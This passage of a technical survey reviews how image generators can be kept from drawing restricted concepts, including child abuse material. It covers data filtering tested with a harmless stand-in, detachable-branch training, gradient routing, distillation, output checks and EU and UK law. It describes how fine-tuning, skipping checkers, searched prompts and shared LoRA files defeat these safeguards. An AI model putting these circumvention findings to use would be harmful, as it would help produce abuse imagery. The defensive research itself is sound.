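The team then trained generators with Stable Diffusion 1's architecture on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each set, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Testing them on abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, so the team used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses representing the sexual content. People hired online judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

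Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a user needed between 7 and 12 attempts with the filtered models, depending on the training set and the method, which is only a few more than with the unfiltered ones. More than one attempt in five with the filtered models succeeded, and at five seconds per picture, 12 attempts take a minute.

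Raters put the children's average age at about 15 in pictures from the filtered models, compared with seven or eight in pictures from the unfiltered ones. One explanation is that the filtered models relied on what they had learned from images of adults. Filtering did have an effect, but a 15-year-old is still legally a child, and the filter was supposed to prevent such pictures too.

Attackers with access to the weights could remove most of the limited protection that filtering gave. After further training on the filtered concept, the CC3M model took one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model took no more. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years. Another common way of altering a model worked equally well with or without data filtering.

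### A test of perfect filtering

A better detector wouldn't necessarily change the result for open-weight models. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that couldn't have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. The Pokémon Sprigatito first appeared in November 2022, after the model's release. In at least 100 attempts with the unmodified model, they never got a picture of Sprigatito.

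They then trained the model on pictures of the character and asked it to show the character wearing glasses, which it did in 87 of 100 pictures. Part of the character's name is Spanish for "kitten", which might have given the model a hint, so they repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled and got 85 of 100.

The model had combined a newly taught part with one it already knew. Removing one part of a forbidden combination is therefore a fragile safeguard when outsiders can retrain the model. The test is more encouraging for a hosted model that outsiders can't alter, though failure in 100 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to 3 percent.

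### What else the models lost

Creţu and colleagues also prompted the models for playgrounds, women and mothers. The LAION-Face model became worse at generating playgrounds after filtering, probably because every picture in that set contains a face and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The CC3M model did not become worse at them, perhaps because more than half of that set has no people in it. Mothers looked older in both filtered models, and the LAION-Face model more often showed women as paintings or in another stylised form.

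False alarms explain only some of this. With a more cautious detector, the LAION-Face model no longer made mothers look older or women more stylised. On CC3M, however, the cautious detector led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers, which the original detector had not done. Overall picture quality hardly changed in most comparisons, so a developer who checked only an average score would miss these losses.

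Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

### How far the result carries over

The most serious doubt is whether images of children wearing glasses are a good stand-in for abuse material. Abuse material is more complicated than a face with glasses added, so it may be harder for models to produce. But glasses can also make a child harder to recognise as a child, so the raters may have missed some successes. Sethi and colleagues found that models that combined colours and shapes almost perfectly could still fail on other pairs, so it is risky to guess from one combination to another. Creţu and colleagues say they can't confirm that the stand-in is a good one.

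The experiment also doesn't isolate composition. Some of the thousands of children the detector missed were probably wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have learned partly from direct examples. Kale and colleagues' models combined the parts without any such examples, but their test used adults' hair instead of children.

Commercial generators also train on far more pictures than either of these sets contains. Creţu and colleagues expect this to make filtering weaker, since the filter would miss more pictures of children in a larger set and a more capable model combines parts better. They note that the stand-in took fewer attempts on LAION-Face than on the smaller CC3M, but this is not very strong evidence, because the LAION-Face filter also missed twice as large a share of the children and that set consists entirely of faces. A larger set might at least reduce the side effects, because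 more pictures of playgrounds without children would remain.

Better detectors could help hosted models. But if 7 percent of the pictures in a set of two billion showed children, a detector that found 99.9 percent of those would still miss 140,000. That number is far above the critical numbers in the small experiments, but as a share of the set it is far below the critical shares, and nobody knows which matters more at that scale. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures contribute to the unwanted ability. If children in the distance contribute little, for example, a detector could safely miss them.

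### What a lawful and ethical test would need

One stand-in is not enough to settle the question. A better study would use several harmless combinations of varying difficulty, including some with whole bodies and unusual poses. It would remove every example of each combination from both the filtered and the unfiltered training data. The comparison is informative only if the unfiltered model can draw the combination. For complicated stand-ins, this probably requires larger models and more data than Creţu and colleagues had the resources to use.

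The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as success. Creţu and colleagues argue that the aim should be a model whose output is useless to offenders, because people disagree about whether some pictures show a child. Applying that standard requires knowledge of what offenders look for, which most machine-learning groups don't have.

For one experiment, the team used public photographs of three child actors. It did not name the actors or publish the pictures, and it planned to delete the models. The researchers later questioned their choice of photographs and wrote that, ideally, they would have asked for consent.

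Kale and colleagues call for audits that produce no images, which would also spare people from having to look at them. Researchers could develop such an audit on harmless combinations, where they can compare its results with the images a model makes. A vetted institution with legal authority would have to do any direct testing on the real concept. If it published only whether each model passed, other researchers could learn which harmless combinations predict that result, without handling illegal material.

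## Training a model so that a concept can be removed later

A developer can decide before training which of a model's weights will learn about a concept, such as garbage trucks. The developer then trains on everything, steers whatever is specific to trucks into those weights, and deletes them before release. This removes the concept only if the rest of the network has learned little about trucks. Filtering pictures of trucks out of the training set would also discard what the model could have learned from them about wet asphalt, shadows and large metal objects. Erasing trucks from a finished model avoids that loss, but the developer then has to find where the model stored what it learned about them.

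### Splitting the prompt

Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, built an image generator this way. Its attention layers have three branches, each with its own weights: a shared branch, one for permitted concepts and one for restricted concepts. (The paper calls the last two "safe" and "unsafe".) Each training example goes through four steps:

1. A label marks the picture as permitted or restricted.
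2. A language model splits the caption. "A white garbage truck on wet asphalt" becomes "a garbage truck" and "a white object on wet asphalt".
3. The shared branch receives the description of the object and scene. The name goes to the restricted branch, or to the permitted branch if the picture shows something permitted.
4. Each active branch calculates its own change to the picture's internal state $x$, and the layer adds both:

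$$x\leftarrow x+\Delta x_{\text{shared}}+\Delta x_{\text{mode}}$$

Here "mode" stands for whichever of the other two branches is active. The rest of the network and the training objective stay the same. The shared branch never receives the word "truck", so it is less likely to learn to link that word to a picture. Before release, the developer deletes the restricted branch.

A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the purpose of the design. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 are permitted and always thin, while 5 to 9 are restricted and can be thin or thick. "A thick digit 9" is split into "a digit 9" for the restricted branch and "a thick digit" for the shared one, so the shared branch learns what "thick" means from restricted digits without receiving their names. After the restricted branch is removed, the model can draw a thick 4, which it never saw in training, and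 no longer draws a 9. The paper shows this only in sample pictures.

A thick 4 is an example of composition, which here works in the developer's favour.

### Results on a thousand classes

The main experiment uses ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Rajan and colleagues permitted 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, and restricted the other 869, which include garbage trucks. They trained three U-Nets from scratch with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 architecture. They measured accuracy as the share of generated pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested class.

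| | Trained on everything | Trained on permitted classes only | Pristine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on restricted classes | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy on permitted classes | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FID on permitted classes (lower is better) | 7.92 | 10.72 | 8.35 |
| Match to the full prompt, permitted classes | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Recall on restricted classes | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Pristine was hardly more accurate on permitted classes than the filtered model, because a model can learn dogs from pictures of dogs alone. It did better on the other things captions mention, such as materials. In a test on a diffusion transformer, the team asked for dogs made of bronze, moss and eight other materials that were common only in restricted pictures. On a similarity score, the filtered model reached 0.689, Pristine 0.740 and the full model 0.771, so Pristine closed about 63 percent of the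 gap. The transfer weakened when the caption split assigned the material to the restricted branch along with the object's name, so developers have some control over what carries over.

The benefit depends on how the classes are divided. When the 150 permitted classes were chosen at random, the Pristine U-Net's accuracy on them was 0.54, no better than the filtered model's 0.55 and well below the full model's 0.71. Its FID, however, was much better than the filtered model's.

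Rajan and colleagues also applied four post-hoc methods to the full U-Net. UCE came closest, with accuracies of 0.07 on restricted classes and 0.79 on permitted ones, but its match to the full prompt fell to 0.31. SAFREE and two recent methods for large-scale erasure, SPEED and ScaPre, left accuracy on restricted classes between 0.24 and 0.30. This comparison puts editing at a disadvantage because it requires a method to erase 869 of 1,000 classes, and UCE had already broken down when erasing 500 artists. The gap would probably be much smaller for erasing ten objects.

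Having the branches from the start also seems to matter. The team added them to a finished transformer and retrained it on all the original data, far more than most erasure methods use. Accuracy on restricted classes fell to zero, but recall on those classes was 0.54, compared with 0.22 for a transformer that had the branches throughout training.

### What the remaining weights may know

Recall estimates how much of the variety in a set of real pictures a model's output covers. On restricted classes, the Pristine U-Net scored 0.25 and the filtered model 0.09. The higher recall could be harmless, since Pristine is supposed to keep the backgrounds, materials and lighting of restricted pictures. It could also mean that the remaining weights contain some information about trucks.

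The architecture gives some reason to suspect the latter. Only the cross-attention layers in the U-Net have separate branches. The self-attention layers and the filters that shape a truck's wheels and bodywork train on every picture, including the restricted ones. The key and value matrices hold only about 2 percent of the denoiser's weights. The branches contain somewhat more than these matrices, but most of the network is still shared. Deleting the restricted branch might therefore stop prompts from triggering the concept while leaving the weights that draw it intact.

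One result counts against the simplest version of this worry. The team wrote prompts that described restricted objects without naming them, such as "a small, glossy red insect with black spots" for a ladybird. The classifier recognised the object in 2.82 percent of the Pristine U-Net's pictures, compared with 2.80 percent of the filtered model's and 32.30 percent of the full model's. The Pristine transformer's rate was 6.20 percent, higher than when the prompts named the object.

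All of these tests used ordinary text. Rajan and colleagues did not fine-tune the model after detaching the branch, so its resistance to relearning is unknown. Results from filtered image generators are discouraging. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of filtering, and Pristine's shared layers were trained on much more of the restricted material than a filtered model is. A direct test would compare how quickly the Pristine and filtered models learn to generate garbage trucks from the same photographs.

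### A messier collection

The team then trained a transformer on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web pictures. They restricted eleven categories, including dogs, dinosaurs, jeans, weapons, famous artworks and fictional characters. A model that reads both pictures and text labelled roughly 38 percent of the picture-caption pairs as restricted. Web pictures rarely have a single subject, so this version has only two branches, and permitted pictures pass through only the shared one.

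When prompts asked for something restricted, the full model drew it 56.42 percent of the time, Pristine 13.29 percent and the filtered model 5.87 percent. On a benchmark of how well models follow permitted prompts, the full model scored 84.21, Pristine 82.31 and the filtered model 79.30. Someone picking prompts at random from the restricted list would need 4 attempts with the full model, 22 with Pristine and 50 with the filtered model for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one restricted image. The true gap between the models could be different, because the automatic judge ignored pictures in which the restricted object looked malformed.

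Pristine therefore recovers more than half of the benchmark points lost to filtering, but it more than doubles the failure rate. Cluttered pictures and missed labels are more likely to be the main causes than the two-branch design, because dropping the third branch on ImageNet raised accuracy on restricted classes only from zero to 1.06 percent. If the labelling model overlooks a dog in the corner of a street scene, the picture counts as permitted and trains the shared branch on dogs.

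The method's main practical limit is that a developer has to list the restricted concepts before training and label the whole collection for them. Rajan and colleagues accept that concepts identified later still need post-hoc erasure.

### Tolerating missed labels

Researchers have studied both missed labels and relearning more thoroughly in language models. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to control where a network learns something. The network makes its predictions as usual, but the training program then blocks or weakens some of the gradients, depending on the example. In its simplest form, the update for weight $i$ on example $z$ is

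$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m_i(z)$ is 0 or 1. Suppose the gradients for two weights are 0.3 and 0.2 on a text about donkeys, and the developer has reserved the second weight for donkeys. The mask is (0, 1), so only the second weight changes.

Cloud and colleagues first tried the idea on a network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a new decoder is a good test because it would have learned to use information that the original decoder ignored.

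Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees. Surprisingly, when some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, though the model became worse at other stories. They call the explanation absorption. Training on labelled forest stories builds features for forests in the reserved weights. Those features also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less about forests.

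Clean separation was harder in a larger model with 0.7 billion weights. The team routed words related to virology, but deleting the reserved weights raised the loss on general text by 1.94, more than on virology text (1.69). A short period of further training repaired most of the damage. After the team also retrained the model on two virology documents, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on virology text.

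Selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masks the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the formula above. The original method had masked gradients further along the network, which let some information through. The newer method treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as restricted updates only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as permitted runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the model learns to work without them.
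- All other text updates everything.

In one test, the team trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then removed the Spanish. It left 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on English plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the equivalent of about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. If the team had instead filtered the labelled Spanish out of the training data, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

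### Resistance to relearning

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology until it matched an ordinary model, which took 350 steps. A model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 350. A model edited after training, using a standard erasure method for language models called RMU, needed only 50.

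Part of that resistance may come from the model being weaker overall, since selective masking slowed general learning by about 5 to 6 percent. When the team compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped at the same level of general ability, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages of retraining. Matching a filtered model is still a much better result than editing achieved.

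In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put each restricted subject into its own small add-on module and tested models with up to 5 billion weights. The developer can include or omit each module, so one training run can produce many versions of a model. When the labels were complete, the results at every size closely matched those of models trained separately on filtered data. Training on filtered data and then adding a LoRA file for each subject is simpler and did about as well.

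The modules had a clear advantage when half the training data lacked labels. The team measured a model's remaining ability as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. On the removed subjects, the modular model scored 0.60, while filtering and the LoRA scheme both scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 is far from zero, partly because a model learns a good deal about any subject from general text. The relearning tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect users with much more data to recover part of a removed ability, as they would with filtering.

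It is uncertain how well this would work for pictures. Rajan and colleagues tried a similar add-on module in their transformer. It suppressed restricted classes almost as well as Pristine (accuracy 0.01 compared with 0.00) but was less accurate on permitted ones (0.85 compared with 0.91). They used ImageNet's own labels, so they didn't test whether a module would absorb unlabelled pictures, which is the main reason to use one.

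### Copying an erased model into a fresh network

Unlike routing, distillation might help a developer who has already trained a model. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has stopped showing an ability, the student may never acquire it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why the student's starting weights matter. They trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. A student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two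 students behaved alike but differed in how much Korean they retained, so even a perfect score on output tests cannot prove that a concept has been removed.

Developers normally don't have an ideal teacher like the English-only model, so the team erased Korean from the bilingual model with ordinary methods and distilled the result into a fresh network. This again made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as for a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when the erasure had been poor. In a parallel test that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, one erased teacher got only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems. Its student was less resistant to relearning than others.

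Training a student from scratch is expensive. To save computation, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the erased model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{erased}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the permitted abilities. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched filtering and retraining with 60 to 80 percent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. If the same ratio held for the first Stable Diffusion, the repair would cost roughly 360,000 to 480,000 dollars on top of the original training.

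The results were weaker on a released model with 2 billion weights. The method slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered a general test score by 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, on data equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training set.

### Distillation in image generators

Developers already distil their image generators, mostly to make them faster. A few-step distilled model generates an image in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared erasing a concept before this distillation with erasing it afterwards, and found similar performance. They also warn that a concept erased beforehand may not stay erased through distillation. Erasing afterwards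 took about 15 minutes on one GPU, whereas distillation alone has taken other teams between 32 and about 2,600 GPU-hours.

They compare the images that the finished models produce, and few-step students usually start from the teacher's weights. The comparison therefore doesn't test the effect that Lee and colleagues found, which depends on the student starting from fresh or badly damaged weights.

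Two other methods combine distillation and forgetting in a single step. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) replaces the teacher's guidance for a forgotten class with its guidance for a permitted one, and it needs no real pictures. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (Leonov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes pictures of the unwanted class into the student's output and trains the student until the mixture matches the teacher's training data. For example, if a tenth of that data is pictures of zeros and the program supplies them, the student has to produce only the other nine tenths. Leonov and colleagues tested this only on small pictures from two simple datasets, and their student starts as a pretrained generator or from the teacher's weights.

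Distilling an erased image generator into a network trained from scratch could also pass on the erased concept. ESD, for example, doesn't target a model's response to a blank prompt. If the distillation data included noisy photographs of trucks with blank captions, an ESD teacher would probably still denoise them, and the student would learn to draw trucks. The developer would need either a teacher that had lost this ability, which gradient ascent comes closer to producing, or distillation data without trucks, which would again require a filter.

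## Safeguards for hosted and downloadable models

A developer who can't fully remove a concept from a model can still stop most people from getting pictures of it if the model runs on the developer's own computers. There, the developer can supplement erasure by checking prompts and generated pictures. The developer can't enforce those checks on a downloaded copy, where erasure is one of the few safeguards that come with the weights.

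### Checks around a hosted model

Suppose a company runs an image service and doesn't want it to draw garbage trucks. It can check each prompt and refuse those that ask for a truck. If a prompt passes, a classifier can check the picture before the user sees it. The company can also log refusals and suspend accounts that keep asking. When somebody finds a wording that gets past the checks, the company can update the checks for every user at once.

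Prompt checks take little compute because they run before the model generates a picture, but a prompt's toxicity is a poor guide to whether the picture will be unsafe. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 8,015 pictures from 5,637 prompts in four collections. Three people labelled each picture for nudity, violence and horror, and a Google tool scored each prompt's toxicity from 0 to 1. In a collection from the message board 4chan, every prompt scored above 0.8, but only 23.1 percent of the pictures were unsafe, partly because many of the prompts were opinions that described little to draw. In a collection built from templates, nearly half the prompts scored below 0.2, but 75.8 percent of the pictures were unsafe.

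This is a somewhat unfair test of prompt checks, since the tool rates offensive language and not what a picture would show. A classifier trained on prompts and the pictures they produced should do better. It would still have no information about the starting noise, which can determine whether a given prompt produces an unsafe picture.

Checking the finished picture avoids that problem but requires a clear definition of what to block. Chen and colleagues compared four automatic detectors with the human labels and traced the disagreements partly to differences in tolerance and partly to abstract or artistic pictures. A detector strict enough to catch the unsafe pictures that a lenient one misses also blocks harmless paintings.

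Erasure gives the company another chance to stop a picture that both checks would miss. Say the prompt check misses 10 percent of attempts to get a truck, the unedited model draws a truck in 80 percent of the attempts that get through, and the output check misses 5 percent of trucks. If the failures are independent, the probability that an attempt succeeds is

$$r=0.10\times0.80\times0.05=0.004$$

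and a user needs 748 attempts for a 95 percent chance of a truck. If erasure cuts the middle figure to 20 percent, $r$ falls to 0.001 and the user needs 2,995 attempts.

But the failures probably aren't independent. Prompts that get past the first check tend not to name the truck, and edits such as UCE and ESD-x are weakest on those prompts. If the edited model draws a truck in 60 percent of the attempts that get through, $r$ is 0.003 and the user needs only 998 attempts. An edit that mainly blocks a name largely duplicates a prompt check that does the same. Gradient ascent would overlap less with the prompt check, but it damages more of the company's other pictures.

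Suspending accounts may help more than any edit to the model. If the company closes an account after five blocked prompts, and the check blocks 90 percent of attempts, a user gets about 5.6 attempts per account on average. Making 2,995 attempts would take roughly 540 accounts. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

### What a user can switch off

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
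|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output checks | Apply to every request | The user can leave them out |
| Steering at run time, such as Safe Latent Diffusion | Applies to every request | The user can leave it out |
| Suspending accounts | Possible | There is no account |
| Updates | Reach everyone at once | Reach only people who install them |
| Erasure in the weights | Users can look for prompts that get around it | Users can also search with access to the weights, or retrain them |
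| Filtered training data | Users can try to combine other concepts | Users can also teach the model what is missing |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a checker that turned explicit pictures black. It ran after generation, so anyone with the code could skip it. Chen and colleagues consider steering methods unsuitable for open-source models because a simple change to the code disables them too.

A developer can't recall a release either. Taking down the official file doesn't affect copies that people already have. Those copies run without contacting the developer, and their owners can share them. Stable Diffusion 2, trained on filtered data, came out three months after version 1.4, yet researchers were still downloading and editing the 1.x models in 2026. Anyone who prefers the older model for its lack of filtering can download and edit it too.

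Work on open-weight risk, much of it about language models, treats this as the central difficulty. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by stage: data curation, training, evaluation, deployment, and later monitoring. It groups unlearning with tamper-resistant training, which aims to make safeguards hard to remove. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), any safeguard added after pretraining has to survive deliberate fine-tuning, and removing it should ideally take effort closer to full retraining. Creţu and colleagues set almost the same target for image generators.

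Nobody has found a reliable way to make safeguards last in downloadable models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical safeguards for open-weight models immature and noted that people had fine-tuned many of these models to do harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. It considered filtering training data more robust, though the evidence for this is less encouraging for image generators than for text models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes unlearning as promising but still at an early stage.

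According to the framework, even after perfect removal, a language model that learns well from its prompt can use knowledge that someone pastes back in. An image generator that accepts reference pictures might have the same weakness, since a user could supply a photograph of an erased concept, such as a garbage truck.

One proposal would make a downloaded model more like a hosted one. The developer would encrypt the weights, and the user's graphics processor would run or modify them only after an authorised decryption step. The framework describes this as promising in concept, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model.

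### Thirteen methods on unsafe content

Chen and colleagues also compared 13 versions of erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the fall in the number of unsafe pictures,

$$EP=\frac{N_{\text{original}}-N}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

so a method that reduces 400 unsafe pictures to 100 scores 75 percent. In the table, the third column covers the four prompt collections. The last covers 501 prompts that an automated search had found without access to the model's weights. The table leaves out four of the weaker methods.

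| Method | What it changes | Prompt collections | Searched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | How the model runs | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | How the model runs | 80.2% | 73.6% |
| Negative Prompt | How the model runs | 71.7% | 34.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 70.6% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 64.0% | 55.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | How the model runs | 58.4% | 32.0% |
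| MACE | Denoiser | 33.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 26.1% | 45.6% |
| ESD-x | Denoiser | 7.9% | 14.6% |

The two columns of results aren't directly comparable. For the prompt collections, the team erased nudity, violence and horror together, using 14 keywords. For the searched prompts, it used a separate version of each method for each theme. This helps explain why MACE did so much better on the prompts that should have been harder.

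Chen and colleagues recommend steering at run time for developers with small budgets. It needs no training and no pictures, only a description of the unwanted concept, and the developer can adjust its strength. They advise against it where security matters and prefer adversarial training, as in AdvUnlearn, which was also the slowest of the weight-editing methods to train. (They call only the steering methods "post-hoc", a narrower use of the term than the one here.)

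Their main reason for that advice, the simple change to the code, applies only to downloaded models, since users of a hosted model can't change its code. At its maximum setting, Safe Latent Diffusion resisted the searched prompts slightly better than AdvUnlearn did. At medium strength, however, it prevented only 3.0 percent of the nudity that the searched prompts produced. The maximum setting also makes pictures worse, with an FID of 33.4 on ordinary prompts, compared with 24.0 at medium strength and 17.8 for ESD-u.

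ESD's low scores are surprising because Komaei Koma and colleagues found that it blocked 93 percent of nudity prompts. On the 4chan collection, ESD-x produced 5.4 percent more unsafe pictures than the unedited model. Chen and colleagues used the published settings, and they suspect that fine-tuning methods need different settings for each concept. A broad category such as "unsafe" is also harder to specify than a single object. The weight-editing methods did worst on horror, which often depends on mood and has no fixed set of objects to suppress.

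These figures cover one old model, and an automatic classifier labeled the pictures. The search also worked without access to the weights, so the last column is evidence about hosted models. Someone with a downloaded copy has more options.

### Why erase anyway?

If a developer learns only after release that a concept causes problems, filtering it out of the training data or giving it a detachable branch requires retraining, while an edit such as UCE takes less than a minute. A hosted service could instead add the concept to its prompt and output checks. Users of a downloadable model can skip those checks, so an edit is the only quick change the developer can make to the weights of the next version.

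Erasure also protects people who never wanted the concept. Chen and colleagues found that prompts with low or moderate toxicity led to safe and unsafe pictures about equally often. Their prompts came from collections meant to be risky, so ordinary requests would produce unsafe pictures much less often, but a person can still get one without using offensive words. An output check can only withhold that picture, while a good edit to the model can replace it with one the person can use, so that a request for a busy street still produces a busy street. Most people aren't searching for the erased concept, so they benefit even if the edit wouldn't survive a determined search.

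Erasure is still useful in a model that people can download. Many people will run whatever version they are given, and a company that builds a children's drawing app on an open-weight model gets the edit without writing its own checks. Someone who wants the erased concept has to find another model, retrain this one or learn how to get around the edit. Even a few minutes of technical work may deter a casual user.

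Erasure is weak here because only one person has to do this work. If somebody trains a LoRA file that restores garbage trucks and shares it, everyone else can download it with almost no effort. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes the most serious case, in which offenders adapt ordinary image generators to make child abuse images and sell the adapted models to others; erasure might delay the first of these offenders by a few hours.

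An edit also has to be worth the damage it does to other pictures. A hosted service with a good output check gains little from an edit that makes people barely recognisable, as STEREO's did when it removed nudity. The developer of a downloadable model has fewer alternatives and might reasonably accept more damage. In both cases, the developer can keep the benefits only by describing the edit accurately. For many methods, evidence can support the claim that the model rarely draws the concept when asked, but not the claim that it cannot draw it.

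### What developers have disclosed

The documented examples rely mostly on filtering and classifiers. OpenAI said it filtered unsafe content from the training data of DALL-E 3, a hosted model from 2023, and it trained separate classifiers for categories such as pornography and violence, according to Chen and colleagues. Stability AI also relied on filtering for Stable Diffusion 2. None of these safeguards erases a concept by editing the finished model's weights.

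Later open-weight models are less consistently documented. When Kim and colleagues studied Flux.1 in 2024, its developer had not published how it aligned the model. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a model fails to draw something because the training data lacked it or because an edit is suppressing it. The difference matters because a suppressed concept may return after harmless fine-tuning.

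### The European ban

The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher figure applies to most companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

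The ban covers systems built for this purpose, such as apps that undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification.

A provider can therefore sell a generator capable of making the banned pictures if its safeguards are adequate. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, explicitly leaves providers free to develop this capability. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the data, training models to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Erasure isn't on the list, but the list is illustrative. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned pictures or make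 them sufficiently unlikely.

The law therefore covers the whole system, including its safeguards, as well as the provider's conduct, since the provider has to correct misuse that people observe or report. It comes close to the effort standard, with one large exception. A provider has to allow for foreseeable ways around the safeguards only if they work without significant technical modification. Changing a line of code to skip a checker probably isn't significant. Retraining might be, although Liu and Zhang's runs took less than seven minutes on one GPU. The preamble sets no threshold. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

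If regulators treat fine-tuning as significant, even a fragile edit could help an open-weight developer comply, because it would at least survive the removal of the checker. Open-source release is not a general exemption, but according to the preamble, corrective measures after a circumvention need only be reasonable for the way the provider released the system. A provider can't repair copies that others hold, but it could publish a corrected version.

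People and companies that use a system ("deployers" in the law) break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental output is not a violation.

### American and British law

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both provisions apply after an image has been made, and the Act sets no standard for the models that generate these images.

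The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program, file or service, including an image generator, for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect in June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text still listed this offence as not in force in August. The Act also criminalises making or supplying nudification tools, according to the UK government.

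This offence depends on what someone made or adapted the generator for. The government states that it will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse, so the offence does not require ordinary developers to erase anything. But it could make erasure somewhat more useful, because a person who retrains a model to restore such a concept commits a crime before generating any images.

The Act also addresses a legal obstacle to testing these safeguards. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law either blocked companies or put them at serious legal risk when they tried to test whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Companies therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed. For the same reason, Creţu and colleagues had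 to use images of children wearing glasses as a substitute in their tests.

UK ministers can now create a legal defence for authorised testers, who may include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The defence needs further regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according to the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. It permits testing without requiring it, so it sets no requirements for models or their providers. The new EU ban also allows testers to check compliance, but only where national law gives them a defence.
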